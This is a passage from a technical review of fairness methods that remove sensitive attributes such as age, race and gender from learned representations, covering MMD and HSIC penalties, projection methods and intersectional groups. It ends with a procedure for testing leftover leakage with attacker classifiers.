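The bandwidth γ sets how quickly the weight falls. Suppose γ is five years, writer i is 30, and the other three writers in the batch are 28, 35 and 50. Their values of K are 0.92, 0.61 and 0.0003, so their weights are 0.60, 0.40 and practically zero. In the comparison sample of all writers, each has a weight of one third. The penalty for writer i is the MMD between these two weightings of the same vectors:

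MMD_i = √(Σ_j Σ_k a_ij · a_ik · k(Z_j, Z_k)), with a_ij = w_ij − 1/(n − 1)

Here n is the batch size, both sums leave out writer i, and k is the Gaussian kernel on Z. The batch penalty averages MMD_i over all writers. It has no trainable weights, so it fits the single loop.

A very large γ makes all the weights equal, so the penalty is zero whatever the encoder does, while a very small γ leaves only one or two people in each comparison. Kong and colleagues choose γ on validation data. According to their theory, the best bandwidth shrinks roughly as n^(−1/5) and the estimation error as n^(−2/5), so halving the error takes about 5.7 times as much data, compared with four times for an ordinary average. The number of coordinates in Z doesn't affect this rate, because the smoothing acts only on S.

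A low penalty limits a generalised parity gap, which is the difference between the average score at each age and the overall average, averaged over ages. The limit applies to classifiers whose scores are smooth functions of Z, so it doesn't directly cover yes-or-no decisions made with a sharp threshold. Averaging over ages also gives rare ages little influence. If 2% of writers are over 70 and a classifier scores all of them 0 and everyone else 1, the generalised gap is only 0.04.

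#### Results with age and with racial composition

Kong and colleagues first tested the estimator on synthetic data for which they could calculate the true value. They drew 100 datasets of 100 people for each of three encoders, and compared smoothing with splitting the attribute into two, three or four bins. Smoothing was clearly more accurate for all three encoders, and the bias of the binned estimate grew with the number of bins. They suspect that this is partly because the distance is a nonlinear function of the distributions, which is also why distances between small samples come out too high.

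They then trained encoders with 50-number outputs on two datasets. On Adult, the sensitive attribute was age in years. On Communities and Crime, where the task is to predict a US community's crime rate, it was the share of residents who are Black. On both, their penalty gave better trade-offs between accuracy and the generalised gap than an adversary or either of two penalties on the classifier's predictions.

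The smoothing method also beat three methods for binary attributes, which were trained on a continuous attribute split into two groups. On Adult, these methods could not reduce the generalised gap below a certain level, however strong the penalty. The closest comparison replaces only the smoothing, using bins instead and summing the MMD between each bin and the whole sample. Adding bins stopped helping beyond ten on Adult and three on Communities and Crime, and smoothing still did better.

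The advantage over penalties on predictions is surprising, since a method that only has to make the predictions fair has more freedom. Kong and colleagues found that one of those penalties reached a lower training loss but did worse on the test data, which suggests overfitting. On two social network datasets, their method and the prediction penalties did about equally well.

HSIC also works with age in years, but the main comparison doesn't include HSIC. This leaves it unclear how much of the advantage over binning age comes from this particular penalty and how much comes from using age as a number.

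### Giving sensitive information somewhere to go

An attribute with several categories, such as race, needs no smoothing. The program can represent each person's group as a list of zeros with a single 1, and HSIC then works for any number of groups. Shkabrii and colleagues build on this approach in FairSplit, which reserves part of the vector for sensitive information rather than only pushing that information out.

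A mask b assigns each coordinate of Z a 1 or a 0. The coordinates with a 1 form Z_f, which the classifier uses. The others form Z_s, which the classifier never receives. The loss applies HSIC to the two parts in opposite directions:

L = CE(C(Z_f), Y) + ρ_f · HSIC(Z_f, S) − ρ_s · HSIC(Z_s, S) + L_comp

The last term, L_comp, makes the vectors within each class similar in Z_f and the vectors within each sensitive group similar in Z_s. Two more weights, λ_f and λ_s, scale its two parts.

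Gradient descent can't train a mask of zeros and ones, so each pass first updates the networks with the mask fixed, then updates the mask by a formula:

b_j = V_s / (V_y + V_s)

V_y is the variance of coordinate j within classes, and V_s is its variance within sensitive groups. The program smooths b_j over batches and rounds it to 0 or 1. The total variance is the same for both groupings, so a coordinate stays in Z_f when it varies more between classes than between sensitive groups.

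That rule alone would let sensitive information reach the classifier. Suppose a coordinate has a variance of 1. Differences between tweets with and without mentions explain 0.3 of it, and differences between age groups explain 0.2. Then V_y is 0.7, V_s is 0.8, and b_j is 0.53, so the classifier gets the coordinate even though it reveals something about age. The HSIC term on Z_f is meant to remove that information.

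The HSIC term on Z_s can't do this, because an encoder can store the same information in both parts. Shkabrii and colleagues measured what each component adds by training networks on CelebA to predict whether annotators had labelled a face attractive, with gender as the sensitive attribute.

| Training | Coordinates used | Parity gap (points) | Average precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 512 | 52.8 | 84.5 |
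| HSIC on the whole vector | 512 | 26.6 | 80.7 |
| Mask added, no losses on Z_s | 391 | 22.2 | 80.1 |
| Full FairSplit | 334 | 18.3 | 80.4 |

The ordinary HSIC penalty accounts for about three quarters of the reduction, and the split accounts for the rest. Adding the split lowers average precision, a measure of how well the classifier ranks positives above negatives, only slightly further. When Shkabrii and colleagues kept the split but removed the HSIC term on Z_f, the average gap rose to 51.7 points, almost as high as with ordinary training. FairSplit took 17 to 22% longer to train than an ordinary classifier.

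#### The parity bound and its conditions

FairSplit comes with an upper limit on one kind of parity gap:

gap ≤ c · B · √(K · d) · √HSIC(Z_f, S)

K is the number of classifier outputs, d is the number of coordinates in Z_f, and B is the largest absolute weight in the classifier. The constant c depends on the group sizes and is at most √2 divided by the share of the smallest group. The classifier must be linear, and HSIC must use linear kernels on both Z_f and S. The gap is the largest distance between two groups' mean logits, the raw scores the classifier computes before turning them into probabilities.

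With two groups, the proof takes three steps. If the groups' mean vectors differ by μ1 − μ0, a linear classifier with weights W gives them mean logits that differ by W(μ1 − μ0). The length of this difference is at most the size of W times the length of μ1 − μ0, and the size of W is at most B · √(K · d). Finally, HSIC with linear kernels is a constant times the squared length of μ1 − μ0. If p is the share of one group, the resulting constant c is 1/(√2 · p(1 − p)), which is 2.8 for groups of equal size and 14.9 if one group makes up 5% of the data.

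Equal mean logits don't guarantee equal acceptance rates. Suppose half the younger writers' tweets have a logit of 1 and half have −1, while a quarter of the older writers' tweets have 3 and the rest have −1. Both means are zero, so the gap in the theorem is zero. But a classifier that accepts tweets with positive logits accepts 50% of the younger writers' tweets and 25% of the older writers' tweets.

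The bound also gives little reason to prefer a shorter Z_f. The number d appears only because the proof replaces the actual size of W with a cruder limit based on its largest weight. Adding coordinates that the classifier ignores and whose means don't differ between groups would raise the bound without changing the gap. In an experiment on Adult, Shkabrii and colleagues varied the length of the whole vector from 32 to 512 coordinates. The parity gap under ordinary training changed little, from 19.8 to 17.5 points, and was smallest for the longest vectors.

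Training uses a normalised HSIC with a Gaussian kernel on Z_f, so its value can't be used directly in the formula. Shkabrii and colleagues instead computed the bound after training. It was 2.0 times the actual gap in mean logits on Adult and 2.4 times on CelebA, but 14.3 times on COMPAS, a dataset of US criminal defendants whose smallest group makes up 5%. The guarantee is therefore weakest for small groups. It also doesn't cover nonlinear classifiers, which could still recover the sensitive attribute from Z_f in every setting the researchers tested.

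#### Three classes, three or four groups

UTKFace contains 23,705 photographs of faces. The task was to sort people into three age classes, with race in three groups as the sensitive attribute. The parity gap here is the largest difference between any two groups in the share assigned to any one class. FairSplit reduced it from 27.9 to 12.6 points, while the F1 score, averaged over the classes, fell from 73.8 to 70.4. The bound was 5.5 times the actual gap in mean logits. One of the two rival methods that could handle this task had a smaller parity gap than FairSplit.

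On COMPAS, the task was to predict whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and the four groups combined gender with age above or below 25. The parity gap fell from 35.2 to 16.8 points, and average precision fell from 69.1% to 66.8%. The largest difference in true positive rates hardly changed, falling from 24.9 to 23.8 points.

These results are averages over five runs. Shkabrii and colleagues chose each method's settings in a way that favoured fairness over accuracy. Among the settings that kept at least 95% of the ordinary model's performance, they chose those with the smallest parity gap on validation data.

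Small groups did less harm in practice than the bound suggests. When Shkabrii and colleagues resampled CelebA so that one gender made up 5% of the training data, FairSplit's parity gap was 18.2 points, about the same as before resampling. A simpler HSIC penalty on the classifier's predictions gave a gap of 19.4 points in the same test, so splitting the vector made little difference there.

### Fair for each attribute, unfair for their combination

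Penalising dependence on two attributes separately can leave Z dependent on their combination. Suppose Z is one bit and each cell of the table below contains a quarter of the writers. The table shows how often Z is 1 in each cell.

| | Black writers | White writers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Men | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Z is independent of gender and of race separately, so a classifier that copies Z satisfies demographic parity for each attribute. But it accepts 80% of Black women's tweets and 20% of White women's. Groups defined by a combination of attributes, such as these, are called intersectional.

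One solution is to treat every combination as its own group, as FairSplit did on COMPAS. If S instead lists gender and race side by side and the kernel is linear, HSIC equals the sum of the HSIC for gender and the HSIC for race, which is zero in the example. A kernel that is 1 only when two people share both attributes detects the dependence.

Combining attributes multiplies the number of groups. Two genders, four races and three age bands give 24 groups, so a batch of 64 people has fewer than three per group on average. MIFair, the method of Monnier and colleagues, has the same problem. It penalises only the classifier's predictions, so it also leaves the encoder's output vector unprotected.

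### Projecting out group differences

*KINDER* (Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) removes differences between groups by a projection instead of adding a penalty to the loss, so there is no λ to choose. The method inserts three steps between the encoder and the classifier.

1. It converts Z into M random Fourier features, Φ(Z), whose inner products approximate a Gaussian kernel. Differences between the groups' average features then reflect differences in the distribution of Z beyond its mean.
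2. It keeps a running average of the features for each group and subtracts the overall average. A singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation, finds the main directions in which the group averages differ.
3. It removes those directions from every person's features and passes the result R to the classifier.

With two groups there is one such direction. If u is a vector of length 1 pointing from one group's average to the other's, the projection is:

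R = Φ(Z) − (Φ(Z) · u) · u

With G groups, the method removes up to G − 1 directions. Running averages help with small groups because they combine data from many batches, although they lag behind an encoder that is still changing. The program needs the sensitive attribute to compute the averages, but not to encode new people. Mogharabin and colleagues apply the projection both during training and afterwards, to a frozen encoder.

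#### What the projection guarantees

This first-order version makes the groups' average features equal if it uses the true averages, but equal averages of R don't make R independent of S. For two groups, the distance between their average features is approximately the MMD of Z, yet the groups can remain distinguishable after this distance is removed. The classifier receives R, not Z, and if M is much larger than the number of coordinates in Z, the features left after removing one direction usually still determine Z almost completely. A nonlinear attacker could then recover any information about S that was in Z.

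Higher-order versions also remove directions in which the groups' covariances differ, and then directions based on third and higher moments. Mogharabin and colleagues tried orders from one to five and chose among them by performance on the main task. They prove that the projection equalises the chosen statistics, and that R is fully independent of S if those statistics determine R's whole distribution, which a few moments generally don't. A separate theorem gives full independence without that condition, but requires each group's vectors to be a linear transformation, plus a shift, of a hidden variable with the same distribution in every group.

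In an experiment on Moji, Mogharabin and colleagues measured how much the order matters by computing the HSIC between the projected features and the sensitive attribute as a fraction of its value before projection.

| Order | Directions removed | Remaining HSIC | Relative change in the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 97.5% | 15.5% |
| 2 | 3 | 68.7% | 36.2% |
| 3 | 4 | 43.3% | 54.0% |

Even the third order left considerable dependence. The first-order result is also odd, because their measure of the difference between group means fell by only 0.2%, when in theory it should vanish. Either the running averages gave a poor estimate of the direction, or the measure differs from the one in the theorem.

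#### Results for intersectional groups

Mogharabin and colleagues first reported mostly favourable intersectional results, then repeated several experiments with three random seeds. The table gives the averages from these repeats. In all three experiments, the groups are defined by combining race and gender, along with age for the hospital data and ethnicity for the eye images.

| Task | Measure for combined groups | Without KINDER | With KINDER |
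|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting death in hospital | Gap (points) | 70.8 | 72.2 |
| Predicting length of stay | Error in the worst group (days) | 8.00 | 8.80 |
| Outlining structures in eye images | Overlap in the worst group (%) | 65.9 | 70.2 |
| Outlining structures in eye images | Gap in overlap (points) | 16.0 | 7.4 |

The two hospital tasks use MIMIC-IV, a database of records from a Boston hospital. For deaths, the gap is the average of four differences between groups: in positive predictions, in accuracy, in true positive rates, and in either true or false positive rates, whichever differ more. This gap narrowed slightly in the original experiment, from 46.6 to 44.8 points, but not in the repeats. Accuracy in the worst group was 50% with and without KINDER. KINDER did raise the F1 score on the main task from 41.7 to 46.2.

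For length of stay, KINDER reduced the average error from 2.62 to 2.54 days and the error in the worst racial group from 3.39 to 3.31 days. But the error in the worst combined group rose, which averages over one attribute at a time would not have shown.

The improvement on eye images from the FairSeg dataset was smaller in the repeats than originally, when overlap in the worst combined group rose from 67.5% to 78.2%. The lead over other methods is also uncertain, because LEACE, which removes the information that a linear classifier could use, reached 69.2% in the repeats, and KINDER's standard deviation across seeds was 5.4 points.

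Tiny groups make all of these figures hard to interpret. In the mortality data, the largest combination of outcome, gender, race and age has 24,464 times as many patients as the smallest non-empty one. There are 72,114 patients in total, so the smallest has at most two. A true positive rate based on two patients can only be 0, 50 or 100%, so a single different prediction can change the reported gap a lot. By the same calculation, the smallest combined group in FairSeg also has at most two images. An evaluation of intersectional groups should therefore report the number of people in the worst group, and probably a confidence interval.

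The mortality results also show that the gap can shrink for reasons other than the projection. When Mogharabin and colleagues replaced the original classifier with a new linear one, the combined gap was about 47 points with KINDER and 45 with LEACE, much lower than in the table. But accuracy fell from about 92% to 80% and 78% respectively, which is worse than predicting survival for everyone. That would be right 89.9% of the time, because only 10.1% of the patients died. The new classifiers evidently made very different decisions from the original ones. With them, the gap was also lower for four of the five rival methods, including LEACE, and slightly higher for the fifth.

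### Missing and wrong attribute labels

All of these methods need the sensitive attribute during training, and organisations often don't have it. In the European Union, Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk AI systems process special categories of personal data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. They may do this only in exceptional cases, where it is strictly necessary and other data would not suffice.

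When only some attribute labels are missing, the simplest approach is to apply the penalty only to people whose label is known and the classification loss to everyone. Shkabrii and colleagues tested this on CelebA by deleting gender labels at random. In separate runs, they kept every gender label but flipped some. They didn't retune any settings.

| Share of labels affected | Parity gap, labels missing | Parity gap, labels wrong |
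|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3 | 18.3 |
| 10% | 21.8 | 28.3 |
| 30% | 28.0 | 53.1 |
| 50% | 36.7 | 54.0 |

The gap with ordinary training was 52.8 points. Wrong labels for 30% of the people therefore cancelled the whole benefit, while missing labels for the same share cancelled less than a third of it.

Much of the damage from wrong labels can be explained by a weaker penalty. If each label in a two-group attribute flips with probability q, regardless of Z, the covariance between the features of Z and the label is multiplied by 1 − 2q. HSIC is a squared covariance, so it is multiplied by (1 − 2q)². That leaves 64% of the penalty at q = 0.1, 16% at q = 0.3 and nothing at q = 0.5. These figures are only approximate for FairSplit, which normalises HSIC. A larger weight could compensate at q = 0.3, because zero dependence on the flipped label would still mean zero dependence on the true one.

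If the training data has no labels for the sensitive attribute, a developer can train a model on other data to predict the attribute and use its output instead of S. Thibaud Leteno and colleagues took this approach for text in 2023. They train one network to predict the sensitive attribute, then penalise the Wasserstein dependence between its internal vectors and those of the main classifier. On the Bias in Bios and Moji datasets, its trade-offs between accuracy and fairness were comparable to or better than those of earlier methods. *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations* extended the method in 2025 by adapting the attribute network from a dataset that has the labels to one that doesn't.

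Such a network's errors do more harm than random label flips because they depend on the same wording that the encoder receives. Suppose the network mislabels 10 of 100 tweets, and the main classifier shows tweets from both *predicted* age groups to more readers at the same rate.

| Predicted age | True age | Tweets | Shown to more readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 18–34 | 45 | 25 |
| 18–34 | 35 or over | 5 | 0 |
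| 35 or over | 18–34 | 5 | 5 |
| 35 or over | 35 or over | 45 | 20 |

The classifier shows 25 of the 50 tweets in each predicted group, so the parity gap measured with the predicted labels is zero. Measured with the true labels, the gap is 20 points, because the classifier shows 30 of the 50 tweets by younger writers and 20 of the 50 by older ones. This is the worst case, because when the true groups are equal in size and the predicted groups are too, parity between the predicted groups limits the true gap to twice the network's error rate.

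That limit is almost useless for age. The network that Elazar and Goldberg trained to predict age from a tweet was wrong 35.2% of the time, which would allow a gap of 70 points. Their network for race was wrong 16.1% of the time, which would still allow a gap of 32 points. The real gap may be much smaller, but checking it requires true labels for at least a sample of people.

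## Testing how much sensitive information remains

A low penalty doesn't prove that an encoder has removed S, because both the fixed formulas and the trained networks miss some kinds of dependence. Researchers therefore test the finished encoder with an attacker, a new classifier that tries to predict S from Z:

1. Freeze the encoder and encode every tweet.
2. Train the attacker on the vectors and ages of some of the writers. It receives neither the tweets nor the encoder's weights.
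3. Have it predict the ages of writers whom neither network has encountered.
4. Compare its accuracy with the best possible guess without Z.

Without Z, an attacker does best by always guessing the largest group. With two equal groups, this guess is right half the time. In the Adult dataset, where about 68% of the people are men, an attacker with 68% accuracy may have learned nothing from Z. Accuracy also varies by chance from test to test. With 1,000 people in two equal groups, random guessing is between 47% and 53% accurate in about 95% of tests.

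If the attacker succeeds, Z contains information about S. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that Z contains none, because a different attacker might still find some. The attacker's cross-entropy gives only a lower bound on the mutual information, just as the adversary's does during training. Gupta and colleagues therefore consider a fairness claim weak if it rests only on a failed attack.

### A new attacker against the adversary

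Elazar and Goldberg used this test to check adversarial training. The table shows how often a new attacker correctly predicted the sensitive attribute from the vectors of encoders trained without and with an adversary.

| Main task | Sensitive attribute | Without adversary | With adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
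| Mentions | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

For age and gender, the adversary removed only a small part of the leakage. Its own accuracy did not reflect the remaining leakage. On the sentiment task, that accuracy was 49.0% after 50 epochs, so a developer watching the training run would have concluded that the vectors no longer revealed race. The attacker that reached 56.0% had the same architecture and used the same training and test tweets. A likely reason is that the attacker trained on fixed vectors, while the adversary trained against an encoder that kept changing.

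Elazar and Goldberg checked whether the encoder had removed race only from the tweets it was trained on. They trained attackers on 90% of those tweets and tested them on the other 10%. The attackers' accuracy was between 58.1% and 64.3%, depending on the task and attribute, so the information remained even in the encoder's outputs for its training tweets.

They also tried to strengthen the adversarial training by giving the adversary more hidden units, raising the penalty weight, and using several adversaries at once. With five adversaries, the attacker's accuracy on race in the sentiment task fell from 56.0% to 54.8%. With ten, the encoder could no longer learn the main task. No setting worked best in every case, and none removed the information completely.

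Attackers with an average accuracy of 56% can still predict the sensitive attribute much more accurately for some people. Elazar and Goldberg trained the sentiment encoder ten times and attacked each version. At least nine of the ten attackers made the same prediction for 946 of about 10,000 tweets, and that prediction was correct for 776 of them (82%). Many of these tweets contained unusual spellings or rare words, which may have appeared too rarely in training for the encoder to learn to hide them.

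### Do the attackers work on new people?

The PAN16 corpus contains tweets by only 436 people, and Elazar and Goldberg randomly sampled their training and development sets from it, so one person's tweets could be in both. An attacker might learn that tweets about a certain football club come from people under 35 merely because one young writer in the corpus often mentions that club.

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiments on age and gender to check for such accidental patterns. They trained attackers on PAN16 and tested them on held-out writers, then on five other collections.

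| Test data | Age, without adversary | Age, with adversary | Gender, without adversary | Gender, with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAN16, held-out authors | 67.9% | 53.5% | 56.8% | 53.7% |
| Tweets by 100 other authors | – | – | 50.9% | 52.6% |
| Tweets from Crowdflower | – | – | 51.6% | 50.7% |
| Blogs | 50.6% | 55.1% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Hotel reviews | 51.0% | 50.3% | 50.4% | 49.3% |
| Other social media | 50.3% | 50.2% | 50.3% | 48.3% |

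Outside PAN16, nearly all the results are close to 50%, even for encoders trained without an adversary. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the attackers had learned patterns specific to one sample, which would not bias decisions about new people. They also showed 28 volunteers the tweets for which the attackers had predicted the writer's gender correctly and with the most confidence. The volunteers could not reliably tell the writer's gender, although a network may use cues that people overlook.

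The methodological criticism is sound, but the conclusion is somewhat too strong. The attackers beat chance on held-out authors from PAN16, though by an uncertain margin. Barrett and colleagues made this test set by removing about 12,000 tweets from the training data. At the corpus average of about 390 tweets per author, those came from roughly 30 people, so a few unusual writers could shift the result by several points.

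The tests on other collections are also limited because Barrett and colleagues applied an already trained attacker to the new data. This shows whether that attacker still works, not whether the vectors contain age or gender. A vendor who knows the ages of some of the new writers could train a new attacker on their vectors, and it might succeed where the old one failed.

Their study doesn't cover race, for which the evidence of leakage is stronger. When Elazar and Goldberg tested their attacker on 166,000 DIAL tweets not used in training, its accuracy on race rose from 56.0% to 59.7%. DIAL has 2.8 million users, so few of these tweets are likely to share an author with the training data. However, the same model inferred race for both sets of tweets, partly from their wording, which makes the attacker's task easier.

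More recent attacks also recovered race. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, applied earlier removal methods to BERT fine-tuned for the main task. They then tried several nonlinear attackers on each encoder and reported the accuracy of the best attacker. Even with the best removal method, an attacker predicted race 12 points above chance on DIAL's mention task and 13 points above on its sentiment task. On Bias in Bios, it predicted gender 14 points above chance.

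Elazar and Goldberg's warning against trusting the adversary to show how much sensitive information remains holds, and the evidence is strongest for race. Their results for age and gender may reflect the 436 people in PAN16 more than Twitter users in general.

### Rescaling the vectors

An attacker can fail just because of how the information is scaled. Suppose one coordinate of Z is 5.000 for every younger writer and 5.001 for every older one. A logistic regression needs a weight of about 4,400 on this coordinate to predict the right group with 90% probability, and ordinary training may never reach a weight that large. If the groups are equally large, standard scaling (subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation) turns the values into −1 and 1, and a weight of 2.2 is enough.

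Gupta and colleagues found this problem in two published adversarial methods, MaxEnt-ARL and Adversarial Forgetting. Both papers had reported that a classifier could hardly predict gender from the methods' vectors for the Adult dataset. Gupta and colleagues attacked the vectors with a network of the same architecture as the adversary used in training. The network could not predict gender at all from the raw vectors, but it could do so easily after standard scaling.

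Standard scaling adds no information about gender. It uses only the means and standard deviations of the training vectors, which anyone with the vectors can compute. Many programmers routinely apply it before training a classifier, so even a vendor with no interest in gender might make the hidden information usable.

To try to fix this, Gupta and colleagues rescaled the vectors inside the adversary too. They added batch normalisation, which standardises a layer's inputs within each batch, at the adversary's input and after its hidden layer, but the results hardly changed. The encoder apparently learned to obscure gender from this adversary as well, and a new attacker could still recover it after standard scaling.

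### An automated search for the best attacker

Researchers usually choose a few attackers by hand, which makes results hard to compare between studies. Cerrato and colleagues replaced this choice with automated machine learning (AutoML), software that searches over ways of preparing the data, types of model and their settings. They tested eight methods on six datasets:

| Method | How it limits information about S | Noise or rounding in Z |
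|---|---|---|
| BinaryMI | Mutual information, computed from units that output 0 or 1 at random | Both |
| DetBinaryMI | As BinaryMI, but without the randomness | Rounding |
| Variational fair autoencoder | MMD | Noise |
| ICVAE | A bound on mutual information | Noise |
| DebiasClassifier | Adversary | Neither |
| Deep Domain Confusion | MMD | Neither |
| NVP | Gathers information about S in one coordinate and sets it to zero | Neither |
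| Learning Fair Representations | Prototypes | Neither, in the software used |

The datasets were Adult, COMPAS, German Credit, a bank's marketing records, and US census data from Alaska and Hawaii. The sensitive attributes were gender, age, and race or ethnicity.

For each method and dataset, Cerrato and colleagues made 15 random splits into training and test data. For each split, they tried 100 combinations of settings with the penalty off and kept the one that did best on the main task. They then retrained the model at 11 penalty weights, from γ = 0, which ignores fairness, to γ = 1, which ignores the main task. The AutoML software trained attackers on the vectors from each retrained model's second-to-last layer. In total, there were 7,920 sets of vectors and about 110,000 attacker fits, or roughly 14 per set.

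For the first four methods in the table, which add noise or round their outputs, the attackers' performance fell towards chance as γ rose, as intended. For the other four, it stayed well above chance at many or all penalty weights.

This difference didn't show in the decisions, where most of the methods reached similar combinations of accuracy and fairness. On COMPAS, the adversarial method made the best trade-offs, yet its vectors still contained information about ethnicity. Cerrato and colleagues suggest that one reason is that a poor classifier is also relatively fair when S and Y are correlated. A method can therefore appear fair because its final classifier is weak, and a vendor could train a better one on the same vectors.

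The experiment can't show that noise or rounding made the difference, because the methods also use different penalties and architectures. Two comparisons help separate the causes. DetBinaryMI keeps BinaryMI's rounding but removes its randomness, and it still worked, so randomness isn't essential. The variational fair autoencoder and Deep Domain Confusion both penalise the MMD, but only the autoencoder, which adds noise, approached chance.

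The tuning may also have put some methods at a disadvantage. It was done with the penalty switched off, so settings that affect only the penalty could not influence the main task and were in effect chosen at random. With better settings, some of the deterministic methods might have removed more sensitive information.

### Can a deterministic network remove information?

Cerrato and colleagues explain their results with a theorem about injective activation functions, which never give the same output for two different inputs. Tanh and the sigmoid are examples. The theorem holds that if a deterministic network uses such functions, every layer keeps all the information about S that was in the input:

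I(Z;S) = I(X;S)

The proof treats the whole network as a one-to-one map. Such a map merely relabels its inputs, so the entropy of Z equals that of X, and the joint entropy of Z and S equals that of X and S. It follows that:

I(Z;S) = H(Z) + H(S) − H(Z, S) = H(X) + H(S) − H(X, S) = I(X;S)

An injective activation function doesn't make the whole network one-to-one. If it did, no penalty could remove any information from the network's output. Each layer first multiplies its input by a weight matrix. *On the Maximum Mutual Information Capacity of Neural Architectures* (2020) shows that a single layer with a bijective activation function loses no information at the activation step, so any loss must come from the matrix.

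#### Layers that reduce dimension

A matrix with fewer outputs than inputs can discard information. Suppose a tweet consists of two numbers. The first, a, measures how conversational it is and has the same standard normal distribution in both age groups. The second, b, measures slang. It has a standard deviation of 1 in each group, a mean of −1 for older writers and a mean of 1 for younger ones, and is independent of a within each group. The encoder outputs a single number:

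Z = tanh(a + w · b)

If the groups are equally large, the best attacker with access to both numbers is right 84% of the time. With access only to Z, it is right 76% of the time when w is 1, 54% when w is 0.1, and 50% when w is 0. The theorem's conclusion is false in this example because the encoder can remove any share of the information by lowering w, even though tanh is injective.

The proof also fails for continuous inputs. According to *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2018), the mutual information between X and Z is then infinite for networks with tanh or sigmoid activations. The entropies in the proof are infinite too, so their difference is undefined.

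The theorem is better supported for a finite dataset. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) explains that a network with injective activations almost surely gives every distinct input in such a dataset its own vector. Two different tweets get the same vector only if the weights satisfy an exact equation, which randomly drawn weights practically never do.

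But this kind of information is of little use to an attacker. If every tweet in a dataset has its own vector, a table listing each vector with the age of the tweet's writer recovers every age, but it doesn't help with a new tweet. To predict the age of a new writer, an attacker needs a pattern that many writers share, and an encoder can weaken that pattern without giving any two tweets the same vector.

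Experiments in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) also suggest that the sensitive attribute becomes steadily harder to recover as vectors are projected onto fewer dimensions. In some configurations, the attacker's accuracy dropped almost to chance.

#### ReLU, rounding and noise

Cerrato and colleagues list three exceptions to their theorem themselves.

The first is ReLU, a common activation function that turns every negative number into zero. If older writers' tweets give −1 at some unit and younger writers' give −3, both become 0 and the difference disappears. *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) notes that trained networks often nearly map each class to a single point. A network that did this exactly would reveal nothing about S beyond what the label reveals. But when Cerrato and colleagues used ReLU in their adversarial method, attackers still recovered S, and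 their success hardly changed with γ.

Rounding can also make different vectors identical. If Z is 0.52 for younger writers and 0.54 for older ones, rounding to one decimal place gives 0.5 for both. Every computer rounds to some extent. With 32-bit numbers, for example, the sigmoid of anything above about 17 is computed as exactly 1. Methods such as DetBinaryMI round far more coarsely, so the encoder has very few distinct values for storing information.

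Noise makes small differences in Z an unreliable guide to the sensitive attribute. Suppose Z is −0.1 for older writers and 0.1 for younger ones. Without noise, an attacker can always tell them apart. If the encoder adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, the best attacker is right only 54% of the time.

This protection depends on how many noisy versions the attacker can get. If the platform encodes the same tweet 50 times with fresh noise, averaging the results raises the attacker's best accuracy in the example from 54% to 76%. *FairNVT* (2026), a method that adds noise to the sensitive part of an image representation, tests this attack by averaging 5 and 50 draws, and reports that averaging makes the sensitive information easier to recover. An organisation that relies on noise should therefore release only one vector per input.

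The theorem therefore doesn't prove that deterministic encoders must fail, and Akbari and colleagues provide evidence that they can succeed. Their method repeatedly trains an encoder to lower the HSIC between its output and S, then keeps a limited set of features for the next round. Without added noise or coarse rounding, it brought the strongest attacker they tested close to chance on both DIAL tasks and on Bias in Bios. Another attacker might still do better, either against these encoders or against the noisy ones that passed Cerrato and colleagues' test.

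### Testing within each label

An attacker that receives only the encoder output Z is the right test for demographic parity. For equalised odds, the attacker also needs the label Y, as an adversary does during training, because Z can be independent of the sensitive attribute S overall and still depend on S among tweets with the same label.

He, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* how a test without labels can mislead in practice. They used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The main task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the sensitive attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. They measured each attack's success by the probability that the attacker scores a random image with a tube higher than a random image without one, counting ties as half, so chance is 0.5.

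Chest tubes are a treatment for collapsed lungs, so predicting the tubes from that diagnosis alone gives a score of about 0.89. He and colleagues used LEACE to remove the tube information by making the average vectors of patients with and without tubes equal. Attackers could still detect the tubes among patients with the same diagnosis, so the resulting vectors revealed something beyond the diagnosis, even though an attacker that received only those vectors scored below 0.89.

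They also warn against testing LEACE on the data used to fit it, because a fully trained linear attacker scores exactly 0.5 on that data by construction, however well it would score on new patients.

### A test procedure

These results suggest the following procedure:

1. Split the data by person. All tweets by one writer should be in the same part, with separate parts for training the encoder, training the attackers, choosing among them and the final test. *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking* (2026), an audit of models for brain recordings, lists overlap between subjects as one cause of inflated leakage results.
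2. Train several types of attacker. These should include a logistic regression, a random forest, and networks with one and several hidden layers, one of them with the same architecture as any adversary used in training. *FairNVT* uses networks with as many as ten hidden layers. An AutoML search can replace this list.
3. Run each attacker on both the raw vectors and the vectors after standard scaling, with means and standard deviations from the training data only.
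4. Choose the strongest attacker on the data set aside for that purpose, and report its result on the final test data. Choosing it on the final test data would exaggerate leakage. With 1,000 test subjects in two equal groups, the best of 20 independent attackers that had learned nothing would score about 53%.
5. Report balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of each group that the attacker identifies correctly. Only 7.4% of the chest X-rays show a tube, so an attacker that always answers "no tube" has an accuracy of 92.6% but a balanced accuracy of 50%. The attacker's training should also give the groups equal weight, or it may learn to ignore the smaller one.
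6. Repeat the test with several random seeds for both the encoder and the attacker. Confidence intervals should come from resampling people rather than tweets, because 10,000 tweets by 30 writers contain much less evidence than 10,000 tweets by different writers.
7. Run the same attackers on an encoder trained without a penalty and on vectors shuffled between people. If they fail on the unpenalised encoder, they are too weak to test the other one. If they beat chance on shuffled vectors, there is an error in the test.
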